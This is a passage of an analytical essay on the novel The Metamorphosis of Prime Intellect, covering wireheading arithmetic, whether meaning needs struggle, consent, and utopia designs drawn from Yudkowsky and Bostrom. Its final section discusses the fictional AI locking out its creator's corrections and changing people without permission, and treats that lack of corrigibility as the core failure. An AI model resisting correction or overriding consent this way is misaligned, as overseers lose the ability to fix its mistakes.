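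Williams's remarks deserve different amounts of trust. He says he isn't a Luddite, and readers should believe him because he is the best authority on his own views. His book could still be Luddite, because people can write stories more extreme than their beliefs. Readers can check his claim that the novel gives no answer against the last page, where it holds up fairly well.

The novel leaves room for the simulation but never gives Caroline or Lawrence a reason to suspect it after the first day, and Williams introduces the idea with an "if". It's best to treat it as an idea for another book. Otherwise, an unfinished sequel would change the meaning of the finished novel, and Caroline's doubts would matter much less because her descendants would never have been in real danger.

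Many people will encounter the story without reading the essays. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) includes it, so it is still finding new readers. It may also become a film. Williams said in a 2020 podcast interview that he had optioned the rights two years earlier to a company that would pitch the story to studios, and the director Zach Cregger has talked on his own podcast about wanting to acquire them. The filmmakers would have to decide whether Caroline wakes up.

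## What does the ending imply about human values and autonomy?

If Caroline never wakes up in Cyberspace, she needs a good reason for what she did to the other fourteen trillion people. Her reason comes out a line at a time in the seventh chapter, between Lawrence's protests. Put in order, Williams has her argue that:

1. Wireheading is irreversible.
2. Given endless time, everybody will fall into it.
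3. A wirehead is no longer human, which amounts to being dead.
4. The Change will therefore cause far more death than it prevented.

### Will everybody become a wirehead?

Wireheading is irreversible mainly because Prime Intellect keeps stimulating wireheads until they tell it to stop, and they never do. It could presumably stop without being told. It already insists on a time limit for Death Contracts, and it could probably insist on one here, with a break in which the person has to ask again. Many would ask again at once. But if 1% of non-wireheads became wireheads each century and 10% of wireheads came back, wireheads would level off at about 9% of the population, ignoring births.

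Caroline gives almost no evidence that everybody will succumb. She says it will happen "just because it is a black hole", and Lawrence comes to agree after reflecting that real black holes would eventually have swallowed all the matter in the universe.

Her prediction is more plausible than it sounds, because small risks add up over endless time. If each person has a 1% chance of becoming a wirehead in any century, and nobody comes back, the chance of avoiding this for 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 1,000 centuries it is 0.004%, which would leave about 600 million of the fourteen trillion people. A risk of one in a billion would lead to the same result, but over a far longer time.

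This only works if the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that the risk in century *n* is 1/(*n*+1)², so that it is one in four in the first century, one in nine in the second and one in sixteen in the third. The chance of escaping for *N* centuries is then

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (*N*+2) ÷ 2(*N*+1)

which gets closer and closer to one half. Half of all people escape forever, even though the first century is twenty-five times as dangerous as it was before.

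The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 1/(*n*+1), it shrinks toward zero and everybody still succumbs.

| Risk in century *n* | Still free after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | None |
| 1/(*n*+1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | None |
| 1/(*n*+1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

As long as no single century is certain to catch a person, some people escape forever if the sum of the risks over all the centuries is finite, and nobody does if it grows without limit. To tell which is the case, Caroline would need to know how the risk changes over time, but she doesn't have figures even for the first six centuries. Lawrence tells her only that there are many others like AnneMarie.

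People who have resisted wireheading for a thousand years may have found something they like better, so the risk that they give in could fall quickly. But they can still request it at any time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, discussed this kind of temptation in his 2008 essay "Devil's Offers". A summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* warns against living where one failure of resolve in a whole lifetime can mean permanent addiction. Few people could avoid such a failure for eternity, so Caroline may well be right about Cyberspace as it stands.

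But Yudkowsky's remedy is much milder than hers. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his advice for anyone imagining a utopia, he writes that dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks. A compulsory break would be an example of such a lock.

### Is a wirehead dead?

Caroline's claim that a wirehead is no longer human fits Prime Intellect's thinking fairly well. The machine recognizes humans by their continuing to want things from it, and a wirehead has stopped wanting anything new.

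The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a much kinder view of artificial bliss in *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do after technology had solved all their problems. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom treats safe wireheading as the worst case and thinks even this would be very good. A person could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth mixed with Einstein's excitement at relativity, then feel a different mixture somewhere else. Someone who walks through the woods and notices the trees isn't dead to the world in Caroline's sense. Her argument works best for people like AnneMarie, who do nothing but feel bliss.

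A bigger problem is that Caroline's argument works only if Prime Intellect counts wireheading as death when it adds up the harm done by the Change, but not when somebody asks for it. If wireheading is death, the First Law should make Prime Intellect refuse to help with it, just as it refuses to let people die. Nobody new would then become a wirehead, and the disaster she predicts would never happen. There is also no disaster to prevent if wireheading isn't death.

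She might reply that nobody explicitly asks to be a wirehead. Lawrence asks to try one neuron at a time, and each step looks harmless. Prime Intellect may not read his mind to find out where the steps are leading. Still, it could refuse all direct stimulation of the pleasure center, and people would lose very little by comparison.

Caroline's final sum is also odd. Without the Change, everyone alive in 1988 would have died within about a century. If they all become wireheads instead, and each counts as a death, they still die only once, and later. At a steady rate of 1% per century, the average person would live about 10,000 years first. The total can only be much larger because there are now fourteen trillion people, up from about five billion. But even a perfect reversal would make all of those people mortal, and they would die within about a century.

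### Does meaning need struggle?

Caroline also tells Prime Intellect that being human requires something to fight, to resist and to work for. This objection to Cyberspace would hold even if nobody became a wirehead, and Williams defends a version of it in his essays.

In the Singularity essay, Williams argues that fun and happiness are states but life is a process. He thinks people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them. He had also spent time in casinos with card counters who found making their first million exciting and their second tedious. They were so skilled that the game bored them, even when they could win or lose a small fortune in an hour.

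Williams makes a related point about work in his technical essay. A spear needs regular replacement and has an obvious use, since its maker can kill a deer with it and eat the deer. Someone who turns hydraulic cylinders on a lathe may never see the crane they go into, and may walk around in a building without realizing that the crane put it up. The pay buys things, but the pleasure of having them soon fades. Williams calls Prime Intellect the last hydraulic cylinder anyone will ever have to turn.

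Immortals who keep growing, whether by having children or by building themselves bigger brains, will run out of room. Williams concludes that they would also need some "un-growth", which mortals get through decay and death and immortals might get by gradually forgetting things. He expects that they would find any workable version unpleasant. Forgetting would at least let card counters enjoy learning blackjack again.

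These examples support a weaker claim than Caroline's, since nobody has to solve a Rubik's Cube to stay alive. The card counters got bored because, as Williams himself says, blackjack is simple enough to master completely, but many things aren't. Gavin notes that scientists in the novel run out of questions for Prime Intellect within a month, and objects that mathematicians and literary critics never would. He also complains that Williams shows nobody learning anything from their godlike teacher, and that the people in this society are much worse at finding their own goals than the average six-year-old.

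Williams himself is also a counterexample. During the building experiments that slowed work on his sequel, he was teaching himself engineering with Google and a garage full of test samples. He found a purpose in this even though his survival didn't depend on it and he had modern technology to help him.

Even Cyberspace offers more struggle than Caroline admits. Over nearly two hundred years, four or five people a day, roughly 300,000 in all, accepted the ordeal Lawrence set for visitors. Only eight flew the spaceship to his island, and five were Death Jockeys who congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left. Caroline spent eighty-six days preparing and building her boat, then crossed about six thousand kilometers of sea in it. For nine months she had the kind of life she says is impossible in Cyberspace. She could answer that Prime Intellect would have revived her if she had drowned,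 but this doesn't seem to have spoiled the trip for her.

People in Cyberspace also can't get friendship by wishing for it. Lawrence's rules stop Prime Intellect from changing anybody without permission, so no one can have it make another person like them. Yudkowsky calls other minds some of the most complicated things people deal with, and tells authors that their characters' lives won't become boringly easy as long as the characters can make things difficult for each other. Lawrence can have nearly anything on his island, but he has been lonely there for 138 years.

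### What a better utopia might look like

Yudkowsky agrees with much of Caroline's complaint. He wants people to do things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand. He thinks a life shouldn't be a series of disconnected episodes without lasting consequences, as the Death Jockeys' lives mostly are. In *Free to Optimize* he worries that help could be so strong that it breaks the link between what people choose and what happens to them, or so reliable that they stop using their own strength.

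But he treats these as requirements for a better utopia, not as reasons to do without one. He would remove drudgery to make room for good challenges, and keep pain but limit it, so that touching a hot stove might leave a blister but a moment's inattention wouldn't put somebody in a wheelchair for life. Neither of Caroline's worlds is like that. In Cyberspace every injury disappears, and in Arkansas hunters die because she won't teach them about the bow.

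Bostrom asks what people could do if they regard wireheading as cheating. In Alexander's account, those who are least strict about this could enjoy art, perhaps with improved taste, or just drink tea, which may be as good at 200 as it was at 100. People who want drama and a chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest. Those who need to be useful could take part in rituals, or honor a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

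Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an available shortcut spoils a challenge. Bostrom thinks people would still enjoy climbing Everest even if they could simply ask to be at the top, because everyone knows that asking is cheating. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads straight past the enemies to the goal. He suggests that the corridor would spoil the game even for players who never took it. Alexander adds that sport might lose its appeal once a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they could lift.

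Both are probably right about some people. Caroline can't forget the corridor, which is why she owns nothing and resents every request. Others might never think about it. Because people differ so much in this, letting them choose how much help they get would make more sense than picking one answer for everybody.

### Why Caroline couldn't leave on her own

Prime Intellect let people choose almost everything except whether to live under it, because it wouldn't let them die and they had nowhere else to go.

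Lawrence had tried to protect consent, but his rule treated changing people without permission as less serious than causing a death, so Prime Intellect could still change people without asking if it saved lives. According to Ahmed's 2016 Goodreads review, Prime Intellect even removed the copies of DNA in people's cells and kept a single copy for each person, along with the information in the brain. This clearly changed people's composition, even though they couldn't tell the difference.

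Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* briefly suggests "utopia-free zones" as a possible way out. No machine would rescue anyone there, and anyone who died would stay dead. This was Alexander's favorite idea in the book, but he asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse there and shouts that they regret the whole thing. Perhaps they would need to agree on a safe word beforehand. Death Contracts raise the same question. Prime Intellect resolved it only because it could revive people afterward, and the First Law rules out a zone where death is permanent.

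Caroline couldn't return to a mortal life alone, so she could only get one by ending Cyberspace for everybody. That counts in her favor. It gives her a grievance against Prime Intellect, and perhaps against Lawrence, but not against the trillions of people who never stopped her from doing anything.

She might also have tried a smaller request. She tells Prime Intellect that she hasn't considered herself human since the Change. If it had agreed, the First Law would no longer have protected her, and it could have let her live and die somewhere on her own. It might not have agreed, and it had treated other non-humans very badly. But she never asks, and uses the point only as evidence against the Change.

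Williams raises this sort of double standard in the second chapter. Mitchell, the military adviser whom Prime Intellect sends out of the room, is furious that it didn't ask first. John Taylor of ChipTec wants to know whether the military asked before it burned My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers massacred civilians. Williams lets Taylor win the exchange, but Taylor's point doesn't make what happened to Mitchell any more acceptable.

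Caroline keeps technology from her descendants because she is afraid of what might follow, which is also why Prime Intellect won't tell Lawrence how it carried out the Change. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* offers a partial defense of her, that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out for themselves doesn't always help them. Somebody might take great pleasure in discovering the bow, but that pleasure is a poor excuse for secrecy when people are dying for lack of what they haven't discovered.

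Caroline's control is at least weaker than Prime Intellect's. A descendant who invents the bow can use it, and she can't object after she dies. Nobody could outlive Prime Intellect or work around it.

### A machine that Lawrence couldn't fix

Williams blames the disaster on this inability to change course. In the Singularity essay, he writes that "Lawrence's real failure" was building a "Seed AI" (a machine that can set off a runaway transformation of the world) that prevents Lawrence from fixing what is wrong.

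On this view, abundance didn't have to end. Lawrence could have rewritten the definition of "human" to protect the aliens, put a time limit on wireheading, and set aside a planet where Prime Intellect would leave people like Caroline alone. Each change would have taken a rule or two, and everybody else could have kept their immortality.

Better rules at the start wouldn't have removed the need for corrections. Williams believes that even a machine as powerful as Prime Intellect would make some mistakes unless its understanding and control were both perfect. In his short story *Passages in the Void*, completely friendly machines still cause human extinction by mistake.

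The First Law itself gave Prime Intellect a strong reason for the lockout, because anybody who could edit the law could weaken it and so allow harm. The more strictly a machine follows such a rule, the harder it is to correct. Gavin lists "corrigibility" among the ideas he associates with the novel. In AI safety, the term means a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He also thinks the novel shows that a machine whose goals are 90% right can still be terrible.

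But a machine that people can correct needs someone to correct it, and the candidates in the novel aren't encouraging. A military representative ordered a nuclear strike on Silicon Valley, which failed only because Prime Intellect had already disarmed the weapons. Williams says Lawrence doesn't seem to have much of an ethical system himself. If Prime Intellect had obeyed whoever sat at the Debugger, one person could have changed the rules for everyone without asking them, much as Caroline and Lawrence did in the end.

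The difference is that somebody could have changed them back. Williams doesn't think abundance is harmless, since he writes that power doesn't make people happy. A Prime Intellect that accepted corrections might still have left people with too little to do, but they could then have told it to do less.
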